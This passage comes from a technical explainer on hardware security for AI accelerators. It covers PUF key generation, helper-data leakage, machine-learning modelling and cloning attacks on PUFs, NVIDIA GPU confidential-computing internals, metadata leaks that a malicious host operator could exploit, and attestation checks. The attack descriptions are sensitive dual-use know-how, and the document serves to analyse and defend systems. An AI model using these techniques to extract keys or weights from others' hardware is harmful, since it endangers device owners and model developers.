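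Using 15 cells per bit requires 3,840 cells and lowers the failure rate to about 0.9%, which is still far too high for a server that must start reliably. A repetition code needs 33 cells per bit to get below one failure in a million.

Adding a second code, called the outer code, corrects errors more efficiently than repetition alone. One such code, the Golay code, turns 12 bits into 24 and can correct up to three errors among them. The chip first encodes its secret with the Golay code, then repeats each resulting bit. When it recovers the key, majority votes remove most errors and the Golay code corrects the few that remain. A 256-bit key needs 22 Golay blocks.

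| Code | Cells | Chance that the key fails |
|---|---|---|
| 7-fold repetition | 1,792 | 1 in 2 |
| 15-fold repetition | 3,840 | 1 in 120 |
| 33-fold repetition | 8,448 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Golay and 7-fold repetition | 3,696 | 1 in 80,000 |
| Golay and 9-fold repetition | 4,752 | 1 in 7 million |

The combination of Golay and 7-fold repetition uses slightly fewer cells than the 15-fold code and fails several hundred times less often. These figures are averages over many chips. In each real chip, the same unstable cells produce errors repeatedly, so some chips would fail much more often than others.

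Published designs aim for similar or stricter limits. *Secure Key Generation from Biased PUFs* (Maes, van der Leest and colleagues, 2015) analyses a generator that combines the Golay code with 8-fold repetition. The generator makes a 128-bit key and fails less than once in a million attempts with up to 15% noise. *A Robust SRAM-PUF Key Generation Scheme Based on Polar Codes* (2017) assumes noise of 15% to 25% and a limit of one failure in a billion, and uses a more powerful type of code.

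Designers can also avoid the least stable cells. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) describes a design that selects only highly stable cells, so a code that corrects a single error is enough. Similarly, a chip with ring oscillators can use only pairs whose frequencies are far apart. But someone has to test each chip at enrolment and store a list of the chosen cells or pairs.

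### When helper data gives away the key

The argument that helper data is harmless depends on cells starting as 0 and 1 equally often. In the earlier example, the helper data 1001001 meant that either four cells started as 1 and the secret bit was 1, or three cells started as 1 and the secret bit was 0. If 70% of cells start as 1, the first possibility is more likely, by 7 to 3.

An attacker can apply the same reasoning to every group of cells. If the helper data for a group contains mostly 0s, the secret bit is probably 1. With 7-fold repetition this guess is right 87% of the time, and with 15-fold repetition 95% of the time. So the extra cells that protect the key against noise also make a biased PUF easier to attack. Hashing the secret afterwards doesn't help, because the attacker can hash each guess too.

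A generator can start with more secret bits than the key needs, to allow for some leakage. The Golay design that Maes and colleagues analyse has 52 spare bits, which keep it secure if between 41.8% and 58.2% of cells start as 1. Kietzmann and colleagues found positions at 40% and 60%, which would be just outside that range for an attacker who knows which way each one is biased. They nevertheless estimate that keys from their own generator have more than 128 bits of security.

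For stronger bias, Maes and colleagues remove it before applying the code, using a method that goes back to John von Neumann. The chip takes its cells in pairs, discards 00 and 11, and keeps the first bit of 01 and 10, which are equally likely even if cells favour 1. A public list records which pairs the chip kept. If 30% of cells start as 1, the chip needs at least 5,334 cells to get 1,000 unbiased bits. A variant that keeps both bits of each kept pair needs 2,794. Neither version is safe if the chip enrols more than once, because noise changes which pairs it keeps, and several lists together can reveal more than a single list does. A third version allows repeated enrolment but needs a stronger code.

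The proof that this method leaks nothing assumes that all cells have the same bias, so it does not apply to the 708 microcontrollers, where the bias varies from cell to cell. If the first cell of a pair starts as 1 on 60% of chips and the second on 40%, the outcome 10 is more than twice as likely as 01.

### What a boot chain gains

A boot chain can use the PUF key as its device secret, or to decrypt a secret held in fuses. The chip has to read the SRAM before any code writes to it, and then overwrite the reading so that later software can't read it. The SRAM must also lose power before the reading. Many microcontrollers keep it powered during a reset, so the chip would read leftover data instead of its fingerprint. Kietzmann and colleagues saw clear traces of old data when the power was off for less than 3 milliseconds, and they note that traces can sometimes last for seconds.

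The chip stores no root key while the power is off. Someone who reads its permanent memory finds only helper data, which doesn't work on any other chip. As Herder and colleagues point out, an attacker who wants the secret in digital form has to extract it while the chip is running. Helper data still needs protection against damage, because any change can prevent the chip from recovering its key.

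The factory doesn't need to know the secret either. *Industry's First Certified Automotive-Grade PUF* (Neustadter, Schrijen and Simons, Synopsys, 2026) describes an automotive design in which the chip enrols itself and nobody injects a key. Kietzmann and colleagues generate even the random secret S inside the chip, from the unstable SRAM cells that cause the reading errors. But their system also lets very small devices send the raw reading to an outside computer, which calculates the helper data. The owner of that computer could then reconstruct the key, so this option requires as much trust as letting a factory inject keys.

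## Can PUFs be cloned, and do AI accelerators use them?

PUFs are called "unclonable" because manufacturing a second chip with the same responses is supposed to be infeasible, but an attacker rarely needs a second chip. Predicting the responses in software or reading out the key that the PUF produces is enough.

### Why software can learn an arbiter PUF

An arbiter PUF has far too many responses to record, but all of them depend on the same few delays. Each stage adds a small amount to one signal's lead over the other, and a stage that swaps the signals also reverses the lead so far. The final lead, Δ, is a sum over the k stages:

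`Δ = w1·Φ1 + w2·Φ2 + ... + wk·Φk + w(k+1)`

The weights w come from the chip's delays and stay the same for every challenge. Anyone can work out each Φi from the challenge. It is +1 if stages i to k contain an even number of swaps and −1 if the number is odd. The response is 1 if Δ is positive and 0 if it is negative.

In a PUF with three stages, the challenge 011 swaps the signals in the last two, so Δ = w1 + w2 − w3 + w4. An attacker who sees a response of 1 learns that this sum is positive. Each further challenge-response pair gives another such inequality. A PUF with 64 stages has only 65 weights, and logistic regression, a standard method, adjusts them until the predictions fit the known responses.

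In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010) used 640 challenge-response pairs to train a model that predicted the responses of a simulated 64-stage arbiter PUF with 95% accuracy. Training took a hundredth of a second. A real arbiter PUF repeats its responses only about 95% of the time if the temperature changes by 45 °C, so a verifier that tolerates this much noise would also accept the model.

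Designers responded with the XOR arbiter PUF, which sends a challenge to several arbiters and XORs their outputs into one bit. This makes the formula nonlinear and the attack much slower. Rührmair and colleagues needed 200,000 challenge-response pairs and 31 hours to attack six arbiters of 64 stages. They reported no successful attack on six arbiters of 128 stages.

Becker (2015), in *The Gap Between Promise and Reality*, got around this defence by sending each challenge several times. If the answer changes, at least one arbiter was probably close to a tie. An attacker can use this to model one arbiter at a time, treating the others as noise, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of arbiters.

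| PUF | Attack | Pairs | Accuracy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arbiter, 64 stages, simulated | Rührmair and colleagues | 640 | 95% | 0.01 seconds |
| One arbiter, 64 stages, simulated | Rührmair and colleagues | 18,050 | 99.9% | 0.6 seconds |
| Six arbiters, 64 stages, simulated | Rührmair and colleagues | 200,000 | 99% | 31 hours |
| Commercial RFID tag | Becker | 1,024 | 85.8% | About 40 seconds |
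| Eight arbiters, 128 stages, simulated | Becker | 300,000 | 95.3% | 3.3 hours |
| 32 arbiters, 128 stages, simulated | Becker | 2 million | 83.6% | 60 hours |

The times aren't directly comparable, since Rührmair and colleagues counted one processor core and Becker's simulated attacks used 16. Adding still more arbiters is a weak defense, because each one adds noise. The simulated PUF with 32 arbiters was only 63.7% reliable.

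The RFID tags in the table were commercial products that their makers promoted for access control and for marking genuine medicines. Becker collected the 1,024 pairs from a tag in under 0.2 seconds. The resulting model was almost as accurate as the tag was reliable (87.5%). Becker loaded it onto a programmable card costing less than $25, and the tag company's test software accepted the card as genuine.

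Attacks have since improved. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) points to neural networks that model harder arbiter variants from fewer challenge-response pairs, and warns that accuracy figures are misleading without the number of pairs used. According to *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026), a model's accuracy can stay near 50%, no better than guessing, until the number of pairs passes a threshold. A failed attack may therefore mean only that the attacker had too little data.

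That matters for new designs that are said to resist machine learning. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) reports that several tree-based models predicted only 50% to 51.5% of one PUF's response bits. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since Ganji and Tajik list several PUFs that were proposed as a remedy for such attacks and later broken with other algorithms. The new PUF also takes 32-bit challenges, of which there are about 4.3 billion. Becker considers it realistic for an attacker to collect billions of responses, at least from a device as fast as the tags, and an attacker who did so might not need a model.

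Another defence is to hash the responses before they leave the chip. Rührmair and colleagues accept that this stops an attacker who can't probe the chip's internal signals, but the chip then needs the error correction and cryptographic circuits that a strong PUF was meant to avoid. Modelling attacks don't apply to an SRAM PUF used only to make a key, because it has a single response and never reveals it.

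### Reading the key out of the chip

To attack an SRAM PUF, someone has to extract its start-up values from the chip. Helfmeier and colleagues did this in 2013, then used a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire microscopic circuits, to alter a second chip so that its memory started with the same values. This produced a physical clone of a device designed to be unclonable, though it took laboratory equipment and a separate effort for each chip.

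Reading a PUF is more worrying than copying it, because anyone who has the start-up values and the public helper data can calculate the key on an ordinary computer and impersonate the chip. Ganji and Tajik describe methods of reading PUFs that may leave the circuit undamaged, so the owner might never notice. They also list attacks that don't open the chip. One exploits the traces of old data that SRAM keeps after a short power cut, and another recovers PUF responses from the error-correction circuit's power consumption.

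Boot code can shorten the time the secret is exposed by erasing the secret and locking the PUF, but an attacker with a probe or a power meter can still take measurements during startup.

### Tampered helper data and ageing

Helper data is public and may be stored in ordinary memory outside the chip, where an attacker can change it and observe how the chip responds. Suppose a chip takes its 256-bit key from pairs of ring oscillators, and the helper data lists which pair supplies each bit. The attacker swaps the first two entries. If the chip still starts normally, the two bits are equal, and if it fails, they differ. After comparing the first bit with each of the other 255, the attacker has only two possible keys left to try.

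A designer can defeat this test by including the helper data in the hash that produces the key. Any change to that data then gives a wrong key, whatever the bits are. Storing the helper data where nobody can rewrite it also works.

Ageing can make an SRAM PUF unreliable without any attack. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) treats this instability as a pattern that develops over a chip's life, because age, temperature and voltage can all flip bits. Designers usually choose stable cells and leave spare capacity in the error-correcting code. If the drift exceeds that capacity, the owner has to enrol the chip again, and a new key needs a new certificate.

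### What AI accelerators are known to use

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each Blackwell GPU has a private signing key that is fused into the silicon at the factory and never exposed to software, firmware or the host. The description doesn't mention a PUF, and no data-centre GPU, TPU or NPU appears to have a publicly documented one.

This doesn't prove they have no PUFs. A vendor could use a PUF to protect the fused secret, as CHIPS Alliance prefers for Caliptra, and not tell its customers.

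PUFs are easier to find in field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can configure, and in small controllers. In 2015, Becker named NXP and Microsemi as companies that used PUFs to store keys in some products. AMD includes a PUF in its Versal chips, which combine programmable logic with processors and, in some models, with engines for AI arithmetic. Synopsys and other companies license PUF designs to chip makers, but that is little evidence of which accelerators contain them.

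Researchers also want to add PUFs to devices already in service. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) reviews 37 "software PUFs", which use software to draw a fingerprint from ordinary components. One of them, G-PUF, overclocks a GPU until its matrix multiplications contain errors, and uses the pattern of errors as the response. Responses differed by about 56% between GPUs and about 10% between readings of the same GPU. If the platform allows it, other designs shorten the timing of ordinary memory until some cells fail, which takes 3 to 90 milliseconds.

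None of this would help a lab that rents its accelerators. Li and Merchant point out that whoever controls the operating system or drivers may be able to query a software PUF repeatedly, replay old responses or change the helper data. On a cloud server, the operator has that control. The approach makes more sense for a company that ships a model on its own cameras or phones and worries about thieves copying the storage.

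PUFs for chiplets, small dies that a manufacturer combines in one package, are mostly at the research stage. Li and Merchant cite a design for authenticating chiplets through the silicon that connects them, but it needs dedicated circuits, so manufacturers can't add it afterwards.

### A PUF and DICE in one boot ROM

*Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT* (Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete public example of a PUF feeding a DICE boot chain. The implementation uses SPIRS, an open platform from an EU research project, with a RISC-V processor implemented on an FPGA. Its boot sequence could work in an AI accelerator, although the system isn't one.

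At enrolment, the chip generates a random seed as the device secret and hides it with the response of a ring-oscillator PUF. The resulting helper data goes onto an external memory card. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key but never learns the seed.

At each start, the boot code recovers the seed, derives the device's root key and compares it with the certificate. If they don't match, the chip halts. Otherwise, the usual DICE steps follow, and the PUF stays locked until the next reset.

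Readings of the same PUF differed by 0% to 2%, and by at most 0.2% after the chip discarded the least reliable tenth of its comparisons. Readings from different PUFs differed by 49.2% to 49.5%, but this result comes from ten PUFs on a single board. All one million attempts to recover a 512-bit key succeeded. Tests in other conditions covered three boards between 10 and 50 °C, but a busy GPU can run hotter.

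Most of the boot time went to copying data from the memory card, and the security steps added less than 1%. Enrolment took about 29 minutes per device. Factories can enrol many devices at once, but that is a long time to keep an expensive accelerator on a test bench, so a production chip would need a faster method.

Sisinni and colleagues don't claim that their helper data resists leakage, and they didn't measure power or electromagnetic signals. They assume that attackers can read the helper data but can't observe the PUF while it works, an assumption that wouldn't hold for an attacker with a laboratory.

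### Locking a model to one chip

A PUF key can also encrypt a model's weights, so that a copy of the stored weights can't be decrypted on any other chip. A company with many devices would probably encrypt the weights once with a single key, then encrypt that key separately for each device.

Some proposals make the model itself depend on the PUF. Li and Merchant describe a scheme by Jiang and colleagues that alters the settings of a neural network's normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through it. The model then gives accurate answers only when the right PUF supplies a credential. In a scheme by Shao and colleagues, the cloud sends the device a challenge, which the PUF turns into a key. The chip uses the key to decrypt the weights in place while it computes. This avoids sending the key over the communications network but requires a purpose-built chip.

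These schemes prevent offline copying, but they don't protect weights that a chip has decrypted into memory an attacker can read. In *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise an earlier hardware lock because it offers no protection once an authorised user has unlocked the model. Such a user can also copy the model without reading its weights, by training a new model on its answers to many questions. This is called distillation, and the copy runs on any chip.

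Lyu and colleagues try to trace such copies instead of preventing them. Each device adds a slight pattern from its PUF to the model's numerical outputs, and a model trained on those outputs inherits the pattern. The owner can then check a suspicious model for the pattern to identify which device leaked. Long retraining or direct interference with the model's internal values can weaken the pattern, though both take effort or reduce quality. A 10-bit PUF response may also contain only about 8 bits of real randomness, enough to tell apart 256 devices.

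### PUF or fuses

Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi conclude from the literature that PUFs, alone or combined with other protections, offer a promising balance for large networks of small devices. Those devices are cheap and exposed to thieves, and they often have no room for a separate security chip. The case for a PUF is less obvious in a data-centre accelerator, which has plenty of room for fuses and security circuits.

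| | Secret in fuses | Secret from a PUF |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The secret stays on the chip without power, so a microscope may reveal it unless the chip encrypts it | The secret exists only while the chip runs, but helper data and error correction can leak |
| Provisioning | The chip or the factory burns the secret once | The chip must enrol and keep helper data; the factory need not know the secret |
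| Failure | Reading needs no correction for PUF noise | Every start carries a small risk, which heat and age increase |
| Certification | Evaluators examine the fuses as part of the whole chip | The same applies, and ISO/IEC 20897 adds requirements and tests for the PUF |

ISO/IEC 20897 is the international standard for PUFs. Part 1 (2020) sets requirements for their outputs, tamper resistance and unclonability. Part 2 (2022) describes how to test these properties by inspecting the design and comparing statistics from the PUFs with set thresholds. Inspection matters because a PUF with good statistics can still be vulnerable to a modelling attack.

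A lab that rents accelerators receives a signature and a certificate whether or not the chip uses a PUF, and it can't tell from them where the chip's secret came from unless the vendor says so. A PUF would reduce the damage from stolen factory records or from a thief who examines a switched-off chip, but it would not help against a vendor that certifies the wrong key.

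## How does an accelerator hide a workload from its host?

A key stored in fuses or derived from a PUF lets the lab recognise a genuine chip. But the lab's weights still have to reach that chip through a server the operator controls, and stay secret while the chip computes with them.

### Why a protected CPU is not enough

A circuit in the CPU's memory controller encrypts everything a confidential virtual machine (CVM) writes to its private memory, using a temporary key unique to that CVM. Disks, network cards and GPUs normally read and write main memory without going through the CPU, a method called direct memory access (DMA). The operator controls these devices, so the CPU blocks them from accessing the CVM's private memory.

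A disk or network card can serve a confidential virtual machine (CVM) without seeing its plaintext. Software in the CVM encrypts the data and puts the ciphertext in shared memory, and the device stores or transmits it. A GPU needs the plaintext because it has to do arithmetic on the data. It therefore needs its own keys, memory that the host can't read, and a secure way to agree on the keys over a PCIe link that the operator may be tapping.

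### Graviton and HIX

The first research designs relied on Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE that isolates part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. Graviton (2018) put the protection in the GPU by changing its command processor, the part that receives work from the driver. Only a GPU manufacturer can make that change, and Gu and colleagues note that Graviton's designers could test it only by emulation.

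HIX (2019) changed the host machine but not the GPU. According to a comparison in *GUARDAIN* by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, HIX needed new SGX instructions and changes to the CPU's memory management and the PCIe hardware. It also moved control of the GPU into a protected enclave. The design kept out a malicious operating system, but someone who tapped the PCIe link or the GPU's memory could still read the data.

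NVIDIA could change its own chips, and its GPUs already had a protected memory region for films that stopped most of the chip's circuits from copying decoded frames elsewhere. It extended this idea to computation and released the result, GPU-CC, with the Hopper generation.

### Four kinds of processor share the work

NVIDIA publishes little about how GPU-CC works internally. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed its design on the H100 by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls from its closed-source ones, and comparing the results with the company's patents.

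| Part of the GPU | Job in GPU-CC |
|---|---|
| Foundation security processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the firmware of the next processor |
| GPU system processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on keys with the driver in the CVM |
| Secure processor (SEC2) | Sets up protected memory, checks signed commands and wipes memory |
| Copy engines | Move data in and out of protected memory, decrypting and encrypting it on the way |

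The driver comes with the GSP's firmware and places it in unprotected memory. This is safe because the FSP and the code it starts check NVIDIA's signatures before running anything.

NVIDIA's accounts differ on which processor switches on the protection and produces the attestation report. It is the FSP in a company talk and SEC2 in the patents. Gu and colleagues think SEC2 is more likely, but conclude that this doesn't affect security because the lab has to trust both processors anyway.

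### Protected memory and the register firewall

GPU-CC divides the GPU's memory into a large protected region, which NVIDIA calls the compute protected region, and a small unprotected one. Once a compute core has accessed the protected region, any attempt by that core to access memory outside it causes a fault. Only the copy engines can move plaintext out of the region, and they encrypt it first. A malicious GPU program therefore can't simply write the model's weights to memory the host can read.

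The host normally controls a GPU through windows in the PCIe address space. One window, called BAR0, exposes the GPU's control registers, and others expose its memory. GPU-CC blocks access to the protected region through the memory windows and filters access to the registers with the BAR0 decoupler. The host can still reach some registers because the operator has to manage the card.

Gu and colleagues wrote a program that imitates a malicious administrator. It read the whole 16 MB register window of an H100 in 4-byte steps, first with GPU-CC off and then with it on. Each pass took 4,194,304 reads.

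| Result of a read | GPU-CC off | GPU-CC on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Another value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Turning on GPU-CC reduced the number of fields with a non-zero value from about 333,000 to 1,042, or by 99.7%. This is a fairer measure than the one in Gu and colleagues' conference slides, which describe the result as hiding 99.78% of control registers. That description overstates the result because most of the window had no readable value even with GPU-CC off.

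NVIDIA has not published what the remaining 1,042 fields do. They may hold nothing more sensitive than temperatures, but outsiders can't confirm this, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain the fields. The scan also tested only reads, so it gives no evidence about writes to registers, which might let an attacker do more harm.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, GPU-CC also disables the debug port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. The server's management controller can read only the card's general health. A special mode lets developers re-enable the counters, and an operator could start the GPU in that mode without telling the lab. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), attestation fails in that mode, so a lab that checks the attestation report would notice.

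### Forty-four keys from one secret

When the CVM's driver loads, it sets up a session with the GSP using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. The two sides agree on a master secret and derive every other key from it. On an H100, Gu and colleagues counted 44:

| Part of the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Management commands, small memory transfers and error reports |
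| SEC2 | 6 | Commands and data sent to SEC2, including orders to wipe memory |
| Copy engines | 32 | Bulk data |

Each of the eight copy engines has four keys, one for each combination of transfer direction and privilege level (operating system or ordinary program), which makes 32 in total. A program that obtained its own keys therefore wouldn't have the keys that the operating system's drivers use.

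Long sessions are a weak point because the more data a key encrypts, the more ciphertext an eavesdropper can collect to attack it. Users should therefore replace keys periodically, but according to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, neither Blackwell GPUs nor Hopper's eight-GPU mode supported this during a session. Hopper tenants in that mode had to shut down the CVM and start another to get new keys.

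### The path of one tensor

A tensor is an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of 16-bit numbers takes up 32 MB. Its journey to the GPU probably looks like this:

1. The lab's software decrypts the matrix inside the CVM's private memory and asks CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, to copy it to the GPU.
2. The CUDA driver encrypts the matrix with a copy engine's key and writes the ciphertext and its authentication tag to the staging buffer, an area of ordinary shared memory.
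3. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
4. The engine checks the tag, decrypts the matrix and writes it to the protected region.
5. The compute cores read the plaintext and work at full speed.

Results return the same way, encrypted with a different key. The host can see the staging buffer and the PCIe traffic, but both contain only ciphertext, and the authentication tag reveals any change to it.

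This account of the data's path is only probable because the CUDA driver is closed-source. Gu and colleagues saw the driver fetch the copy engines' keys and call an encryption library, but they describe the rest of the path as "reasoned speculation". NVIDIA's white paper supports the main steps, since Nertney and Mandakolathur also describe encrypted data passing through shared memory to the GPU's DMA engines. NVIDIA calls the staging buffer a bounce buffer.

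To start a GPU program, the CPU sends the GPU a list of arguments and a description of how to divide the work among the cores. Without GPU-CC, it sends these as plaintext. With GPU-CC, Gu and colleagues expect the driver to encrypt them and SEC2 to fetch and check them, but they could not observe this.

### What still leaks

Gu and colleagues found six kinds of path between the CVM and the GPU. GPU-CC encrypts most of the data sent over these paths, but parts of the older driver software still leave information in shared memory.

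| Path | What it carries | What the host can observe |
|---|---|---|
| GSP commands | Management orders and replies | Queue positions, message numbers and the number of pieces in each message |
| GSP memory transfers | Small amounts of driver data | The time taken, which is longer for large transfers |
| Memory faults | Reports of faulty memory accesses | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
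| Unified memory | Pages moving between CPU and GPU memory | Queue pointers and completion signals used to set up the secure channels |
| Memory wiping | Orders to erase freed memory | The orders themselves and the signals that they are complete |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts and GPU programs | Unknown, because the driver is closed |

An operator could exploit such a leak in the command queues, for example. A table in shared memory lists the address of every page in the queues, and its first entry is the table's own address. The operator can check the start of each 4,096-byte page in the machine's memory until one contains its own address, then use the table to find the queues. The commands are encrypted, but the operator can see when each one passes. If a command takes up several slots, the number of slots often reveals its type.

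The operator can also overwrite the queue positions. Gu and colleagues warn that this could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, though they don't report carrying out such an attack. The operator still couldn't forge a command, because that would require the session key.

Researchers timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor (GSP) over the life of one confidential virtual machine (CVM). Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, and transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. Someone timing the channel could therefore tell a large transfer from a small one, but couldn't tell 8 bytes from 256 or learn their contents.

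Memory wiping has a different gap. SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, so the signal it sends when a wipe is complete is unprotected. A host that faked this signal might cause the driver to reuse memory before SEC2 had cleared it. The host wouldn't gain direct access to the old data, because the firewall still blocks the protected region and the GPU wipes its memory during a reset.

These experiments revealed the timing of the work and some of its structure, but no weights, prompts or keys. Gu and colleagues expect encryption to make it harder to reconstruct a model from bus traffic, but they didn't test whether the remaining metadata would be enough. They propose encrypting the metadata too and making transfers take a constant or slightly random time.

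The unknown path matters most to the lab because the lab's weights and its customers' prompts take the CUDA route. No leak is known there, but that is weaker evidence of security than it would be for an open driver. The results also come from a single H100 with drivers from the 550 and 570 series, and NVIDIA may have changed the software since Gu and colleagues reported the problems.

### From one GPU to a rack

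GPU-CC at first gave each CVM only one GPU, which is too few for the largest models. NVIDIA later added a mode for Hopper called Protected PCIe, in which one CVM receives all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. The PCIe traffic stays encrypted, but the NVLink traffic between GPUs doesn't, because NVIDIA removed that encryption to improve performance.

In this mode, one tenant has the whole server and attestation also covers the switches, so other tenants can't listen in. An attacker who tapped an NVLink connection could still read the data the GPUs send one another. A Hopper tenant therefore chooses between one well-protected GPU and eight with unprotected links between them, as the August 2025 release notes list no configuration in between.

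Blackwell has encryption circuits in NVLink, but NVIDIA's documents initially conflicted on whether customers could use them. The August 2025 white paper describes up to eight GPUs in one CVM with encrypted links, while the release notes from the same month allow only one GPU. The white paper evidently described a hardware capability that the software did not yet support. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer later confirmed that eight B200 GPUs worked with full NVLink encryption under the 590 driver. NVIDIA now lists the feature for both the B200 and the B300.

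Nertney and Mandakolathur present direct access as an alternative to the staging buffer on Blackwell. The GPU would read the CVM's private memory over an encrypted PCIe link, so software wouldn't need to encrypt each transfer. But according to release notes for the 590 driver cited by Gu and colleagues, both generations still supported only the staging buffer. Linux gained its first support for the encrypted link in February 2026.

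Direct access should be safer in one respect, because programmers no longer have to decide which data to encrypt and can't forget to encrypt some of it. But the CVM has to trust the GPU with its private memory.

Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack by encrypting every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the NVLink network, according to NVIDIA specifications reported by VentureBeat. The system has since entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. Gu and colleagues tested only Hopper, so their results can't confirm that the newer systems have closed the gaps in metadata.

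| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in GPU memory | Plaintext, behind the firewall | No memory encryption in the B200's release notes | Announced encryption covers buses; stored data unclear |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Software encryption through a staging buffer | The same, with direct encrypted access planned | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted in hardware | Encrypted |
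| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |

Encrypting a bus protects data in transit, but the data may still be unencrypted in memory. Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside the chip's package, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package. One Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, has memory chips outside the GPU and, according to the August 2025 release notes, encrypts the traffic to them. The difference is probably because a wire on a circuit board is much easier to tap than one inside the package.

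### Accelerators that don't trust the host CPU at all

Wang and colleagues sort the 51 designs in their survey by where the controlling component sits. In host-type designs such as HIX, trusted software on the CPU guards the accelerator. In accelerator-type designs such as Graviton and the H100, the accelerator or an added security device does this. Mixed designs divide the job. Forty-two of the designs rely on a CPU TEE, and 43 work with only one type of accelerator. Only 12 have published source code, so the difficulties Gu and colleagues had with closed software are common.

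Dhar and colleagues object that relying on the CPU adds the CPU's maker, the CVM's operating system and the GPU driver to the trusted computing base. Their alternative, GuardAIn, requires trust only in the accelerator. They built it by changing the firmware and software of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a data-centre NPU, without new hardware.

In GuardAIn, the model's owner and the data's owner each set up a separate encrypted channel to the NPU. The host carries the ciphertext into the NPU's memory but has no key to decrypt it. Before decrypting anything, the NPU deletes the address mappings that let the host reach that memory. It encrypts the results before restoring the mappings.

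The host also sends the NPU its list of tasks, so it could still add a task that copies the decrypted weights somewhere else. GuardAIn checks the integrity of the whole computation before it starts, which should expose the extra task.

The approach suits the lab's three-way distrust because the lab and its customers don't have to show each other their data. But with no trusted CPU on the server, anything that needs plaintext must run on the NPU or on the owners' own machines. GuardAIn also serves only one tenant at a time, which Dhar and colleagues consider reasonable because large models leave little memory to share. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits needs about 147 GB of memory, more than any accelerator in their comparison has. GuardAIn doesn't defend against side channels.

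### Google, Amazon and AMD

Published research covers NVIDIA's main rivals in much less detail. Of the four industry designs that Wang and colleagues include, only the H100 is an accelerator. The other three, AMD's SEV-TIO, Intel's TDX Connect and Arm's RME-DA, prepare a CPU to accept a trusted device. A tenant can benefit from them only if the accelerator supports the matching protocols.

For TPUs, the survey lists one research design, AccShield (2023), and nothing from Google. It has no entry for Amazon's Trainium. For AMD's GPUs, it lists Honeycomb (2023), which needs no new hardware. Honeycomb analyses each GPU program before loading it to make sure the program can't access someone else's memory, and relies on AMD's SEV-SNP for the CPU side. The open networking standards of AMD's Helios rack, which VentureBeat contrasts with NVIDIA's built-in confidential computing, don't by themselves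 hide a tenant's data from the host.

Given these gaps, the lab can't assume that rented TPUs, Trainium chips or AMD GPUs have an equivalent of GPU-CC. They may still have protection, since a survey of designs can miss commercial features. The lab would need the provider to document which memory the host can't read, which links are encrypted, and who holds the keys.

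## How does a remote party check an accelerator?

GPU-CC protects the lab's weights only if it is enabled on a genuine GPU with sound firmware. The lab has to verify this from signed reports before it sends anything secret.

### One check of an NVIDIA GPU

Gu and colleagues also traced a complete check of an H100. A failure means something different at each step:

1. The verifier chooses a fresh nonce, which the GPU must include in its report. A report with any other nonce may be an old recording.
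2. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates. NVIDIA's root key vouches for a key for the GPU model, which vouches for a provisioning key, which vouches for the identity key in the GPU's fuses. The identity key vouches for the attestation key. If a link is missing or wrong, nothing shows that NVIDIA made the chip, and the lab may be dealing with an emulator.
3. The verifier asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. If it has, NVIDIA no longer vouches for that key, perhaps because somebody has extracted it.
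4. The GPU returns its report, signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or a setting, and gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware). If the signature doesn't match, someone has altered the report or a different key signed it.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the records. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in a known good state. It reveals which record differs, but not whether the cause is an attack or a faulty update.
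6. If everything matches, software in the confidential virtual machine (CVM) can switch the GPU to its ready state. Until then, the GPU runs no workloads.

Three of the five certificates come from the driver. A malicious driver could supply a false root certificate and a matching chain for a fake GPU, so the verifier replaces the root with its own copy. An operator could also hide a revocation by blocking the revocation query, so a strict verifier has to treat a missing response as a failure, even though a network fault is the more likely cause.

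The GPU derives its attestation key from a fused secret and the firmware's measurements, as in DICE.

The ready state protects the tenant from using an unchecked GPU by accident, but it gives the lab no evidence. According to CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of H100s on Google Cloud, the ready state doesn't appear in the attestation report. Carelessly written software in the CVM could also mark the GPU as ready without checking anything, so the lab needs to know what software the CVM is running.

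### Adding the CPU's report

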